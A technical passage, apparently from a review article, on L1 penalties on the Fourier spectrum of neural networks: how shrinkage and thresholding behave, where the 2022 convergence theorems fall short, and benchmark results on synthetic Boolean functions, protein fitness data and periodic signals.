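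These algorithms compute the spectrum of a given function and would need further work before they could be used in training. In its review of protein models, *Beyond Tokens* (2026) distinguishes researchers who regularise the function's spectrum during training from those who recover interactions from a finished model's predictions. q-SFT or GFast could replace the decoder in EN-S, or one could penalise the buckets from their first stage, as HashWH does for bits. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) avoids the estimation problem for Boolean functions by building the parities into the network as fixed components and training the network to select and combine them.

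A penalty would also have a different meaning for inputs with many values. The interaction between two bits is a single coefficient, while the interaction between two sites with 20 possible amino acids each is spread over up to 19 × 19 = 361 coefficients. The L1 norm of these coefficients depends on the arbitrary numbering of the amino acids from 0 to 19, although the total energy of the interaction does not.

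## When does the penalty work against the task loss?

A Fourier penalty cannot improve a network's fit to its training data, because the parameters that minimize the total loss have a task loss at least as high as those that minimize the task loss alone. Any increase in task loss is worthwhile only if the fitted function is closer to the truth on new inputs or easier to interpret. The increase is easiest to calculate when the labels cover every input.

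### Soft thresholding

Suppose that the training data contain each of the 2ⁿ inputs equally often, that the task loss is the average squared error, and that the network can represent any function. Write c_S for the Fourier coefficients of the labels. By Parseval's identity, the total loss splits into a separate problem for each parity:

Σ_S [(f̂(S) − c_S)² + λ|f̂(S)|]

When c_S and f̂(S) are positive, the slope of one of these terms is 2(f̂(S) − c_S) + λ, which is zero at f̂(S) = c_S − λ/2. If c_S is smaller than λ/2, that point is negative, and the minimum is at zero instead. The same holds for negative c_S with the signs reversed. The penalty therefore sets coefficients with magnitude below λ/2 to zero and moves the rest λ/2 closer to zero. Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding and the reduction in the surviving coefficients shrinkage.

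With true coefficients 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the fitted coefficients are 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The added squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.09. Shrinking the two terms worth keeping accounts for 0.08 of this, and dropping the third accounts for only 0.01.

Shrinkage matters less when only the sign of the output counts. The majority function on five bits has six coefficients of size 3/8 (for the five single bits and the product of all five) and ten of size 1/8. With λ = 0.4, the ten small coefficients become zero and the other six shrink to 0.175. The squared error is 0.40, a large part of the function's energy of 1, but the sign is correct on all 32 inputs.

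The penalty does much more damage to a function whose energy is spread over many small coefficients. One such function splits ten bits into five pairs and returns +1 if the number of pairs in which both bits are −1 is even, and −1 if it is odd. This rule is short, but all 1,024 of its coefficients have size 1/32. Any λ of 1/16 or more sets all of them to zero, while λ = 1/16 reduces the coefficient of a single parity only from 1 to 0.97.

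These examples have exact labels, so the penalty can only do harm. Now suppose that each of the 1,024 ten-bit inputs has one label with noise of standard deviation 1, and that the true function has three large terms. Averaging over the inputs leaves noise of standard deviation 1/32 in each coefficient. An unpenalised network that fits the labels perfectly reproduces this noise, so its mean squared error against the true function is 1,024 × (1/32)² = 1. With λ = 0.24, the threshold of 0.12 is almost four standard deviations of the coefficient noise, so hardly any pure-noise terms remain. The penalty also shrinks each of the three true terms by 0.12, but the expected error still falls to about 0.05.

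### Remedies for shrinkage

The table applies several remedies to the coefficients 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, again with exact labels on every input.

| Method | Fitted coefficients | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 0.09 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 0.03 |
| Penalty on the square roots of the sizes, set to remove coefficients below 0.2 | 0.98, 0.46, 0 | 0.012 |
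| Penalty on the number of terms, set to remove coefficients below 0.2 | 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 0.01 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.4, then refitting | 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 0.01 |
| Penalty on the squares, λ = 0.4 | 0.71, 0.36, 0.07 | 0.10 |

Lowering λ is the easiest way to reduce the shrinkage of the coefficients, but it also lowers the threshold and lets more noise through. Refitting instead uses the L1 penalty only to select terms, then estimates their coefficients in a second fit without the penalty. For a network, this means computing the spectrum after training, listing the terms that survived, and fitting only their coefficients to the labelled data by least squares. The result is a short formula instead of a network. To keep the network, one could continue training with a penalty only on the terms not on the list. Either way, the second fit relies on the first one's selection, so it cannot restore a missing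 term, and it removes the shrinkage from any spurious term that was selected.

A penalty on the number of terms avoids shrinkage, but it has no useful gradient. When the data don't cover every input, the best value of each coefficient depends on which other terms are included, so finding the best subset can require searching through all combinations of terms. EN-S approximates this search by repeatedly searching for the best function with k terms, so it does not shrink the terms it keeps.

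The square-root penalty is a compromise that pushes less on larger coefficients. *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization and automated model discovery* (McCulloch, St. Pierre and colleagues, 2023) compares penalties of this family in small networks that learn formulas for how materials deform. The weights in these networks belong to candidate terms of a material law, not to a Fourier expansion, but the problem of choosing terms is the same. McCulloch and colleagues concluded that the L1 penalty gives sparse formulas but introduces a strong bias, and preferred to penalise the number of terms. Their main network had only eight candidate terms, or 256 possible subsets, while a function of ten bits has 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets of parities.

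McCulloch and colleagues also show that too strong a penalty can change the result. In a two-term model of human brain tissue, the best unpenalised fit had weights 0 and 0.84. Strong sparsity-promoting penalties cut the second weight to 0.59, 0.49 or 0, depending on the power the penalty raised the weights to. With powers above one, strong penalties made the first weight non-zero. In the eight-term network, they repeated each setting 100 times from different starting weights. With either the square-root or the L1 penalty, most runs ended in one of two one-term formulas, so the surviving term depended partly on chance.

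### Cross-entropy and confidence

Classification networks usually minimise the cross-entropy instead of the squared error. The output f(x) is then a logit, so the network assigns probability 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) to the label +1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label under the network.

Suppose the label is a single parity χ_S. The best function is f = aχ_S for some a > 0, with the same loss on every input:

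ln(1 + e^(−a)) + λa

Without the penalty, a larger a is always better, and the logit grows for as long as training continues. With the penalty, the slope is zero when 1/(1 + e^a) = λ, which gives

a = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

For λ = 0.01, the best a is about 4.6. At the best a, the probability of the correct label is exactly 1 − λ, which is 99 per cent here. If λ is ½ or more, the best a is zero and the network learns nothing.

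The cap is lower for functions with more terms. If a ±1-valued function has k non-zero coefficients of equal size, the same calculation gives a confidence of 1 − λ√k. With λ = 0.01, the confidence is 98 per cent for the majority of three bits but 68 per cent for the rule with five pairs of bits. For the latter rule, the network outputs 50 per cent everywhere if λ is 1/64 or more.

If a fraction q of a parity's labels are wrong, the correct confidence is 1 − q, and the penalty lowers it to 1 − q − λ. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy is unchanged, but the predicted probabilities are too close to 1/2. Multiplying all logits by a single factor chosen on held-out data can correct this without adding any terms.

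A penalty that has little influence at the start of training can dominate near the end. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes more confident, while the slope of the L1 penalty stays the same.

### When the data do not cover every input

In the ideal case, every input appears equally often, which makes the parities uncorrelated in the data. Real datasets rarely have this property. Let d_S be the difference between the coefficients of two functions on S. Their mean squared difference on the data is

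Σ_S Σ_T d_S d_T G(S, T)

where G(S, T) is the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) over the labelled inputs. With complete data, G(S, T) is 1 when S = T and 0 otherwise, and the formula reduces to Parseval's identity. With 100 labelled examples of 13 bits, G is a table with 8,192 rows and a rank of at most 100. Many different changes to the spectrum then leave all predictions on the labelled inputs unchanged.

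If x₁ equals x₂ on every input that occurs, the functions x₁, x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ make the same predictions, and all three have an L1 norm of 1. They therefore have the same task loss and the same penalty. Similarly, x₁x₃ equals x₂x₃, and x₁x₂ equals the constant term. Terms also collide in HashWH's buckets, but HashWH draws new buckets at every step, while these collisions are permanent. Which term a trained network uses depends on its architecture and random starting point, so finding x₁ but not x₂ in a network does not show that only x₁ matters.

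The penalty also depends on the network's outputs for inputs that never occur. If x₁ = x₂ in all real data, a network that returns x₁ when x₁ = x₂ and +1 otherwise predicts as well as x₁ does. But its expansion is ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂), so its L1 norm is 2 instead of 1. Training lowers the penalty by changing the outputs for inputs where x₁ ≠ x₂. This doesn't affect the task loss if the network can change those outputs separately, but the same parameters usually affect its outputs for real inputs too.

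Weaker correlations can lead the penalty to select the wrong term. Let the true function be ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and suppose that a fourth bit, x₄, always equals the majority of the first three in the data. The average product of the true function with x₄ is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for each of x₁, x₂ and x₃. With λ = 0.6, the function with the lowest total loss is 0.45x₄, which contains none of the true terms. If x₄ were independent of the other bits, the same penalty would keep all three true terms, each with a coefficient of 0.2.

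On data like the training data, 0.45x₄ has a squared error of 0.28. If x₄ is no longer correlated with the majority in new data, the error rises to 0.95, which is worse than the 0.75 from predicting zero everywhere. Refitting doesn't help, because it only raises the coefficient of x₄ to 0.75.

### What the theorems of 2022 prove

Aghazadeh and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which a network trained with the exact penalty comes close to the true function. The true function is a network with parameters θ* and has at most k non-zero Fourier coefficients. The training set has N labelled examples of n bits each, and each label is the true function's output plus independent noise of standard deviation σ. Let Err(θ) be the mean squared difference between f_θ and the true function on the labelled inputs. The learner cannot compute Err because it has only the noisy labels.

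The first theorem makes three assumptions:

- The slope of Err always reveals the direction of θ*. With high probability over the data, (θ − θ*) · ∇Err(θ) ≥ C‖θ − θ*‖² for every θ and some constant C > 0. This is the restricted secant inequality, which is weaker than strong convexity.
- The second derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters never exceed a constant μ in size.
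- At θ*, the output's sensitivity to the parameters, averaged over all inputs, is at most a constant L.

The penalty strength must be a sufficiently large multiple of σ√((n + ln(1/δ))/N), where δ is a small failure probability, and N must exceed a threshold that grows like n³ + nk. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every point at which the gradient of the total loss is zero satisfies

‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ constant × (σL/C) × √(k(n + ln(1/δ))/N)

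Going from 13 to 26 bits multiplies the number of parities by 8,192 but raises this bound only by a factor of about √2. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound. Since λ is proportional to σ√(n/N), the bound is roughly proportional to λ√k, as is the error from shrinking k coefficients by λ/2 in the ideal case.

The second theorem replaces the first assumption with quadratic growth, Err(θ) ≥ C‖θ − θ*‖². This condition doesn't constrain the direction of the slope, so training could stop at a poor solution. The theorem therefore also requires a training error below a constant times (C/μ)². It gives the same rate, although the printed bound omits the σ that the proof includes. The true function has a training error of about σ², so with very noisy labels the network may have to fit some of the noise to meet the training error requirement.

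The third theorem establishes a lower bound by constructing a class of functions for which every learning method has an expected error of at least a constant times σ√(kn/N) on some function with k terms. No method can therefore improve on the rate under these assumptions alone. The class is a linear model with a separate parameter for each parity, not a neural network. The proof that it meets the assumptions uses on the order of (n + ln(1/δ))2ⁿ⁺³ examples. For 13 bits, that is more than 850,000, or over 100 for each possible input.

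The theorems are of little help in understanding training with scarce labels, which is the paper's intended use. The recommended λ is proportional to the noise, so it is zero when labels are exact. This follows from the assumption that the slope of Err leads to θ* from any starting point, which means exact labels determine the function without a penalty. But when labels are scarce, many functions fit them perfectly, and the penalty mainly serves to choose among those functions.

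Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. If a network has more parameters than there are distinct labelled inputs, moving the parameters in some direction leaves every labelled output unchanged to first order. Err then grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance in that direction, so no positive C satisfies either condition. The paper's experiments on real data used 30 labelled sequences, fewer than the number of parameters in any practical four-layer network.

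### How well small networks meet the assumptions

Aghazadeh and colleagues tested quadratic growth on 1,000 inputs of 13 bits, with labels from the function 3x₁ + 4x₂x₃ + 5x₄x₅ + x₁₂. They added random noise to all of a network's parameters, measured how much its outputs changed, and recorded the smallest change relative to the variance of the noise. For a fully connected network with 222 parameters, perturbed up to 500 times, the minimum was 6.02. For a convolutional network with 1,551 parameters, perturbed 6,000 times, it was 19.5. The values rose during training.

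These minima need two corrections to give values of C, because they add up the changes over 1,000 inputs and leave out the number of parameters, which the squared distance ‖θ − θ*‖² includes. The corrected values are about 0.00003 and 0.00001. The number of examples that the theorems require grows as 1/C², so values this small greatly increase it.

Random perturbations are also unlikely to find a violation. The convolutional network has 551 more parameters than the test has inputs, so its outputs do not change to first order along at least 551 independent directions. Random noise almost never moves the parameters only along these directions. The experiment therefore shows that a typical perturbation changes the outputs, but the assumption is about every perturbation.

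Permuting neurons breaks the global version of both conditions. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not the function. Err is then zero at a point away from θ*, which neither condition allows. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million such orderings. The paper therefore divides the parameter space into regions, one around each reordered copy of θ*, and requires the condition only within each one. The theorems then guarantee that training finds the true parameters up to a reordering, which is enough for prediction.

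Continuous symmetries need a similar correction. A ReLU unit's weights can be rescaled by an arbitrarily small amount without changing the function, so equivalent parameters lie arbitrarily close to θ*, and even the local condition fails unless distance is measured to the nearest equivalent network. The paper mentions that its argument extends to other symmetries, but leaves open when gradient descent reaches the kind of solution that the theorems describe.

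### One penalty under three training objectives

An L1 penalty can also fail to produce sparsity at all. de Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, looked for short formulas that identify the phases of a quantum system. In their benchmark, the system was a 3 × 3 grid of nine spins, each of which gives one of two values when measured. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers, first separated the measurements into phases. The authors then fitted the formula

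f(x) = Σ αᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

over all 36 pairs of spins, using three objectives. The first was the cross-entropy for deciding whether a measurement belongs to a given phase. The other two matched the gradients of the formula to those of the autoencoder, either with respect to the spins or with respect to the physical settings of the system, such as the strength of a magnetic field.

With the cross-entropy, adding the sum of the |αᵢⱼ| to the loss left far fewer large coefficients. The remaining ones closely matched the known physical quantity, the correlation between diagonal neighbours on the grid. Without the penalty, the formula for one phase had depended mainly on the wrong pairs, directly adjacent neighbours. With the two gradient objectives, the penalty mostly shrank the coefficients without making them sparse.

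The penalty did not harm the classification. When the boundaries of the phase in the training labels were shifted in three ways, the rank correlation between the formula and the physical quantity that defines the phase was 0.969, 0.990 and 0.980 without the penalty, and 0.990 in all three cases with it.

One likely reason for the difference is that the objectives depend differently on the formula's scale. The paper notes that matching normalised gradients amounts to matching their directions. Multiplying every αᵢⱼ by 0.1 does not change the direction of the formula's gradient, so training can lower the penalty tenfold without removing any terms. With cross-entropy, the same change would lower the confidence and raise the task loss. The strength of the penalty may also have contributed. The benchmark does not specify it, and the same value can be strong for one objective and weak for another.

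The coefficients αᵢⱼ are weights in a fitted formula, not the spectrum of the autoencoder. They are Fourier coefficients of that formula, all of degree two, only if the spins take the values ±1. The paper's comparison with spin correlations suggests this coding, but it describes measurements in general as 0 or 1. With 0 and 1, each product xᵢxⱼ combines a constant, two single-spin terms and an interaction. The benchmark is therefore evidence about L1 penalties on a formula's coefficients, and only indirectly about penalties on a network's spectrum.

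### Choosing λ

A suitable λ depends on the units of the labels. With squared error, multiplying all labels by ten multiplies the coefficients by ten and the task loss by a hundred, so λ must be ten times larger to have the same effect. With cross-entropy, λ is the amount of confidence the model loses on a single parity.

The search for a useful λ can be restricted to values below a limit computed from the labelled examples. Let M be the largest absolute value, across sets S, of the average of y χ_S(x) over those examples. With squared error, the zero function minimises the total loss once λ reaches 2M. With cross-entropy and ±1 labels, this happens once λ reaches M/2.

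The formula in the 2022 theorems is harder to use directly because it contains the unknown noise level σ and an unspecified constant. With 13 bits, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, it sets λ to 1.6σ times that constant. It is more useful as a scaling rule: with four times as many examples, λ should be half as large. The formula includes a factor of √n because λ must exceed the largest of 2ⁿ noise terms. That maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of terms, and so with √n.

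Aghazadeh and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, training with several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on labelled examples held out from training. With only 30 labelled examples in total, the held-out error is very uncertain. They also tried training for 100 epochs without the penalty. Once they switched it on, the penalty lowered the validation error on a fluorescent protein with 13 varied sites without raising the training error.

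Cross-validation selects λ for prediction, and the best value for prediction is usually too small for finding the right terms. In the earlier example with ten bits, three true terms and noisy labels, the expected error is lowest at λ ≈ 0.14, where it is about 0.023, but about 22 spurious terms survive alongside the three true ones. Raising λ to 0.24 removes all the spurious terms about nine times in ten, but shrinkage doubles the error to 0.046. Refitting the three remaining terms reduces it to about 0.003, so someone who wants both a readable list of terms and accurate predictions can use the larger λ to choose the terms and then refit them.

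## Does the penalty improve prediction when labelled data are scarce?

The penalty improved prediction in almost all experiments with few labelled examples. The evidence comes from experiments because the assumptions of the 2022 theorems fail when labels are scarce. Researchers trained the same network with and without a Fourier penalty on a small labelled sample, then compared its predictions on other inputs. In most experiments, they reported R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the test labels. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and predicting the average label every time gives 0. The gain in R² ranged from a few hundredths to more than 0.1.

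### Random sparse functions of 13 bits

In their 2022 paper, Aghazadeh and colleagues trained a four-layer network on three families of random functions. The first consisted of single parities of degree one to five. The second consisted of functions with ten degree-two terms, whose coefficients follow a power law. The third consisted of staircase functions with 18 terms: three single bits, six pairs and nine triples. For each setting and training-set size, they ran five trials and counted a trial as a success if the test R² was at least 0.45.

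The network needed more examples for higher-degree parities and for power laws that fall off slowly, which make a function less sparse. The penalty reduced the number of examples needed for success in all three families.

The threshold for success is lenient, since a network passes even if it outputs the correct parity multiplied by 0.26. The paper describes the staircase coefficients both as equal and as following a power law. If all 18 are equal, the single bits and pairs account for half the energy, and a network could pass without learning any of the nine triples. The test therefore shows that the penalty helps a network learn a roughly correct function from fewer examples, but not that the function is accurate.

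### What an ordinary network gets wrong

Gorji and colleagues examined the errors in more detail. Their target functions had ten input bits and five equal terms, one of each degree from one to five. Each training set had 200 random examples. They drew five functions, five training sets per function and five random starting points per training set, which gave 125 runs for each method. With only ten bits, they could compute the network's whole spectrum after every epoch.

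The ordinary network learned the low-degree terms first and never learned the high-degree ones. It also learned low-degree terms that the target did not contain. At degrees two and three, the error in the coefficients fell and then rose while the energy at those degrees kept growing, so later training was adding false terms.

The two failures are probably connected. On 200 random inputs, the average product of two different parities is typically about 0.07 in size instead of zero. Among the 165 parities of degree two or three, the best match for a given high-degree parity often reaches 0.2. A network that has not learned the high-degree term can therefore lower its training loss with low-degree terms that happen to resemble it on the sample but not on other inputs.

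The exact penalty recovered all five terms. HashWH came closer to this as the number of buckets rose from 2⁵ to 2⁸, and EN-S also learned some of the high-degree terms. All three methods left fewer false low-degree terms than ordinary training. By Parseval's identity, these smaller errors in the spectrum mean better predictions over all 1,024 inputs.

Gorji and colleagues say they tuned the methods on the labels of the other 824 inputs. Someone with only 200 labels could not do this.

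### Longer synthetic inputs

The next experiment used inputs of 25, 50 and 100 bits. Gorji and colleagues gave each target 25 terms of degree at most five, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in their scaling. Training sets ranged from 625 to 5,000 examples for 25 bits and from 2,500 to 20,000 for 100 bits. HashWH had a higher test R² than the ordinary network and EN-S for every input length and sample size. EN-S did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

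With 50 and 100 bits, however, even the best R² values were only around 0.5 or lower. This is probably because gradient descent still struggles to find high-degree terms in a network, even when the penalty makes them preferable to many false ones. The labels probably contained enough information, since they had no noise and the lasso's guarantee depends on the number of true terms times the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 25 terms among the 79 million parities of degree up to five on 100 bits, that product is about 455, far below 20,000.

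### Noisy inputs can favour the wrong function

A preference for simple functions causes a different problem when the input bits contain errors. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped each training bit with probability p, kept the labels correct, and tested the trained networks on clean inputs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time. When the target function was the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40, with 2,000 training examples, the median transformer of 300 runs reliably beat the best LSTM. But transformers usually failed on random functions of a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy validation data was close to the best possible.

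Flipping each input bit at random with probability p multiplies the measured effect of a degree-d term by (1 − 2p)ᵈ. With p = 0.1, a single-bit term keeps 80 per cent of its size and a degree-five term keeps 33 per cent. The best predictor for noisy inputs can therefore be simpler than the true function. For example, suppose the true function is −1 only when three bits are all −1. If the three observed bits are all −1, the true bits are too with probability (1 − p)³. Once p exceeds about 0.21, this probability is below one half, so the best prediction from noisy inputs is always +1.

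Peters and colleagues attribute the failures to this effect combined with the transformers' bias toward simple functions. In a case they designed to trap a transformer in an incorrect solution, penalizing high sensitivity freed it. A Fourier penalty would not help with the three-bit function above, because the constant +1 has a spectral L1 norm of 1, lower than the true function's 2.5.

### Bacteria and a fluorescent protein

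To study interactions between mutations, known as epistasis, biologists have measured every combination of mutations in a few small sets. In 2021, Aghazadeh and colleagues used four such datasets on the fitness of bacteria, and in each the five largest Fourier coefficients explain more than 80 per cent of the variance. But the *Escherichia coli* dataset has only five sites, and so 31 coefficients besides the constant. Even if these were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the five largest would explain a little under 60 per cent.

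In each of 20 random splits, every model trained on 31 per cent of the variants, which for *E. coli* is ten of 32. On all four datasets, the network with the exact penalty had the highest R², ahead of baselines that included the lasso and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. It beat the same network without the penalty by more than 0.1. The comparison was fair to the unpenalised network, whose architecture had performed best on validation data without the penalty. With so few variants, each test set is tiny, so the average over 20 splits is much more reliable than any single result.

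A larger test used a fluorescent protein from the sea anemone *Entacmaea quadricolor*, with 8,192 variants across 13 sites. Aghazadeh and colleagues trained on 20 to 100 variants, validated on the same number, and tested on 3,000 others. The penalty raised R² by more than 0.1 at every training size. The unpenalised network needed up to three times as many training variants to reach an R² of 0.7.

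These are the method's strongest results on real data, partly because the validation set was also small. Even with the largest of these training sets, training and tuning together used only 200 labels. The protein suits the penalty unusually well because each of its sites has two states, so every bit string is a real variant, and because its spectrum is very sparse. Gorji and colleagues cite the original analysis of the data, in which 1 per cent of the coefficients, or about 80, reproduced the measurements with an R² of 0.96.

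EN-S was slightly less accurate than the exact penalty on this protein, but it still clearly outperformed the unpenalised network when it evaluated the network on only 1,678 of the 8,192 variants.

### Thirty labelled sequences

In their 2022 experiments with 30 labelled sequences in total, Aghazadeh and colleagues drew ten random splits of each of three datasets. One covered the same fluorescent protein. The other two record how cells repair DNA after the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts it, at 1,521 sites in the genome of T cells, a type of immune cell, and at 287 sites in a cancer genome. For these two, the input is the DNA sequence around the cut, and the label is the average length of the deletion that the repair leaves.

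The penalty lowered the network's average error and the variation in that error between splits. The penalised network outperformed a lasso applied directly to the Fourier coefficients, which suggests that the network contributes something beyond sparsity. The paper calls the result "competitive" with random forests, gradient-boosted trees and support vector machines, but those baselines ran with their software's default settings, so tuning might have improved them. Penalties on the weights also reduced the network's error, but by less than the Fourier penalty did.

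### HashWH on proteins and graphics processors

Gorji and colleagues tested HashWH on four real datasets. They used 40 to 200 training examples to predict the brightness of the 13-site protein and the running time of a matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The second task, SGEMM, has 14 settings encoded as 40 bits. They used 200 to 2,000 examples to predict the fitness of variants of GB1, the protein domain with four varied sites, and the brightness of avGFP, which has 236 sites.

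The experiments used five training sets of each size, with five networks trained on each set. HashWH had a higher R² than the ordinary network, EN-S, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and the lasso on nearly all datasets and sample sizes. The margin was sometimes smaller than on synthetic functions.

Only the training labels were scarce in this experiment. Gorji and colleagues split the data not used for training equally into a validation set and a test set, so a network trained on 40 fluorescent proteins had about 4,000 more for validation. For GB1, the validation set had about 74,000 variants. They used the validation labels to choose λ and the number of buckets and to decide when to stop training. The same labels were available for every method, but they could choose among 12 combinations of settings for HashWH, while the ordinary network had no penalty to tune. The results therefore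 show how well HashWH can predict with a nearly ideal λ. Its advantage could be smaller if there were only 40 labels in total for both training and tuning.

### Large coefficients or low degree

Gorji and colleagues also tested whether low-degree functions approximate real data well. For the 13-site protein and SGEMM, they first fitted random forests with a test R² of nearly 1 and computed their Fourier spectra. They then deleted coefficients, either highest degree first or smallest size first, and measured R² on held-out data after each deletion. For the same number of remaining terms, keeping the largest coefficients gave better predictions than keeping those of lowest degree.

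Parseval's identity nearly guarantees this result for the protein, because that dataset contains every possible input. The result for SGEMM is more informative, because one-hot encoding makes most bit strings impossible and so the identity does not guarantee it.

The deletion test starts from an accurate function, which a learner with few labels does not have. On 13 bits there are 92 parities of degree at most two and 8,100 of higher degree. A search restricted to the 92 has far fewer chances to select a false term. A bias toward low degree can therefore help with very small samples, even if the best approximation to the full data contains some high-degree terms.

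### Why the gains are smaller on some real data

The penalty improves prediction less when there are more labels, because the labels rule out more of the wrong functions on their own. On the 13-site protein, Aghazadeh and colleagues found that the gain shrank with larger training sets but was still positive at 200 proteins.

The gain also depends on the function's spectrum. EN-S improved prediction less on avGFP than the exact penalty did on the 13-site protein. Aghazadeh and colleagues suspect that single-site effects explain most of the variance in avGFP and that the rest is spread over many small interactions. An ordinary network already learns single-site effects well, and a sparsity penalty tends to remove small terms. In the HashWH experiments, the synthetic functions had their energy spread evenly over degrees one to five, so there were more high-degree terms that the penalty could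 help recover. Gorji and colleagues suggest that this partly explains their smaller margins on real data.

On GB1, with 2,000 training proteins, EN-S raised R² by only slightly more than 0.035. Aghazadeh and colleagues point out that GB1's four sites have just 16 possible combinations of interacting positions, compared with 8,192 for 13 sites, so the penalty has fewer combinations to exclude. The one-hot encoding may also have limited the gain, because the spectrum is defined over all 80-bit strings, and almost none of them represent proteins.

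EN-S did worse in the later comparison than in the paper that introduced it. Part of the difference may come from tuning. Gorji and colleagues tried three values for each of its two penalty constants, but on the longer synthetic functions they fixed the number of decoder buckets at 2⁷. The method itself may be another cause. Early in training, EN-S pulls the network toward a sparse function made up mostly of low-degree terms. It does not shrink the false terms among them, whereas HashWH penalizes every nonzero bucket.

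In the experiments with longer inputs, training also stopped once ten epochs had passed without improvement on the validation data. This may have left EN-S little time to correct a function that it updates only once per epoch. EN-S did learn high-degree terms in the ten-bit experiment, where training ran for hundreds of epochs, but the inputs were also much shorter, so either the longer training or the shorter inputs could explain the difference.

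### Extrapolating periodic signals

Sparsity has a different role when the test inputs lie outside the training range. In *Periodic Signal Recovery with Regularized Sine Neural Networks*, Robin, Scaman and Lelarge (2022) trained networks on a periodic signal over a short interval and tested them far beyond it. A ReLU network cannot succeed at this because its output consists of finitely many straight pieces. Beyond some point the output is a single straight line, which is periodic only if it is constant.

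Their network instead computes

f(x) = Σᵢ [aᵢ sin(ωᵢx) + bᵢ cos(ωᵢx)]

and learns the frequencies ωᵢ as well as the weights aᵢ and bᵢ. The amplitude of unit i is rᵢ = √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²). An ordinary L1 penalty on the amplitudes made the network sparser but did not solve the problem, because it has no preference between one unit of amplitude 1 and two units of amplitude ½ with almost the same frequency.

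Suppose the true signal is cos(2x) and the network has learned ½cos(2x) + ½cos(2.01x). Over the training interval from 0 to 10, the network's two waves are almost identical. By x = 314, or 100 periods of the true signal, they have opposite signs and cancel.

Robin and colleagues therefore used the penalty −Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ), which is lower when one unit carries the whole amplitude. For a total amplitude of 2, it equals −1.14 with one active unit and −0.74 with two equal ones. They also spaced the initial frequencies evenly and started all amplitudes at zero. They faded out the penalty during training, so the final stage minimises only the task loss and avoids the shrinkage that a permanent penalty causes.

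With 1,000 noiseless samples of a single cosine, the method's error beyond 100 periods was several orders of magnitude lower than that of competing networks. On a signal with 25 harmonics, the method still did best, but its error grew with distance because the learned frequencies were not exact multiples of the lowest one. The network took 13 to 20 minutes to estimate a single frequency, while a periodogram, the standard method of scanning for the strongest frequency, took less than a second. Robin and colleagues present the experiments as a demonstration for theorists, not as a practical tool.

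*Robust Fourier Neural Networks* (Jeong and Han, 2024) obtained sparse frequencies without an L1 penalty. The network takes a fixed list of sines and cosines and multiplies each by its own trainable weight before the next layer. The contribution of each sine or cosine then depends on a product of two weights, and gradient descent on such products tends to produce sparse solutions. Without the extra weights, the network often overfitted noisy labels. Jeong and Han proved that the extra weights identify the true frequencies, but only for restricted sets of frequencies and sufficiently large coefficients.

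### Newer protein benchmarks and language models

The experiments with Fourier penalties on proteins used random splits of variants into training and test sets. A harder test is to train on variants with few mutations and predict those with more. *Beyond Tokens* uses such a split of GB1, with 424 training variants that have at most two mutations and 8,309 test variants that have three or four. It compares ordinary networks with networks that represent pairs of sites explicitly, using 20 random starts for each.

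Representing pairs explicitly made pairwise interactions easier to read from the first layer, but did not improve the test R² or the recovery of three-way and four-way interactions. Adding one or two hidden layers to an ordinary network improved its predictions and its recovery of three-way interactions. The paper did not train any network with a Fourier penalty.

A Fourier penalty could matter a great deal on such a split. Suppose the true function of three sites is x₁x₂x₃, with +1 for the original amino acid and −1 for a mutation. The function

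1 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

gives the same output for every variant with at most two mutations. For the triple mutant, it gives 7 instead of −1. It has the lower degree, but its L1 norm is 7, compared with 1 for the true function. A bias toward low degree would favour the wrong function here, and a Fourier penalty would favour the right one. If the true function had only single-site and pairwise terms, the penalty could make the opposite mistake.

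Protein engineers with few labels now often start from a protein language model, a network already trained on a large collection of unlabelled natural protein sequences. Soldát and Kléma (2025), in *Directed Evolution of Proteins via Bayesian Optimization in Embedding Space*, used the internal vectors of such a model to choose which variants to measure next. These vectors led to better proteins for the same number of laboratory measurements.

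These experiments don't show whether a Fourier penalty or a protein language model predicts better from a given number of labels. The Epistatic Net and HashWH papers compare their methods with tree ensembles, the lasso and ordinary networks, but not with a protein language model. HashWH's lead over its baselines in 2023 therefore doesn't show that it is competitive now.

A language model adds information from natural proteins, while the penalty adds only the assumption that interactions are sparse. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026) connects the two for analysis by splitting the internal vectors of the language model ESM-2 into a component for each set of interacting sites. One could also train a small network on a language model's vectors and penalise the spectrum of the combined function. For 13 two-state sites, the exact penalty would remain practical to compute if the language model's parameters stayed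 fixed, because the model would need to process the 8,192 variants only once.

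## Can a person read a function that has few Fourier terms?

A short list of Fourier terms helps a reader only if the terms are correct and the reader can work out what they mean together. A penalised network usually predicts better when labels are scarce, but good predictions don't guarantee that its terms are correct or that a reader can understand them together.

### Whether the surviving terms are the right ones

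In the *E. coli* experiment, Aghazadeh and colleagues trained each model on about ten of the 32 variants. They then ran it on all 32 and correlated its Fourier coefficients with the measured ones.

| Model | R² with the measured coefficients |
|---|---|
| Network with the exact Fourier penalty | 0.67 |
| Lasso on single sites and pairs only | 0.53 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.51 |
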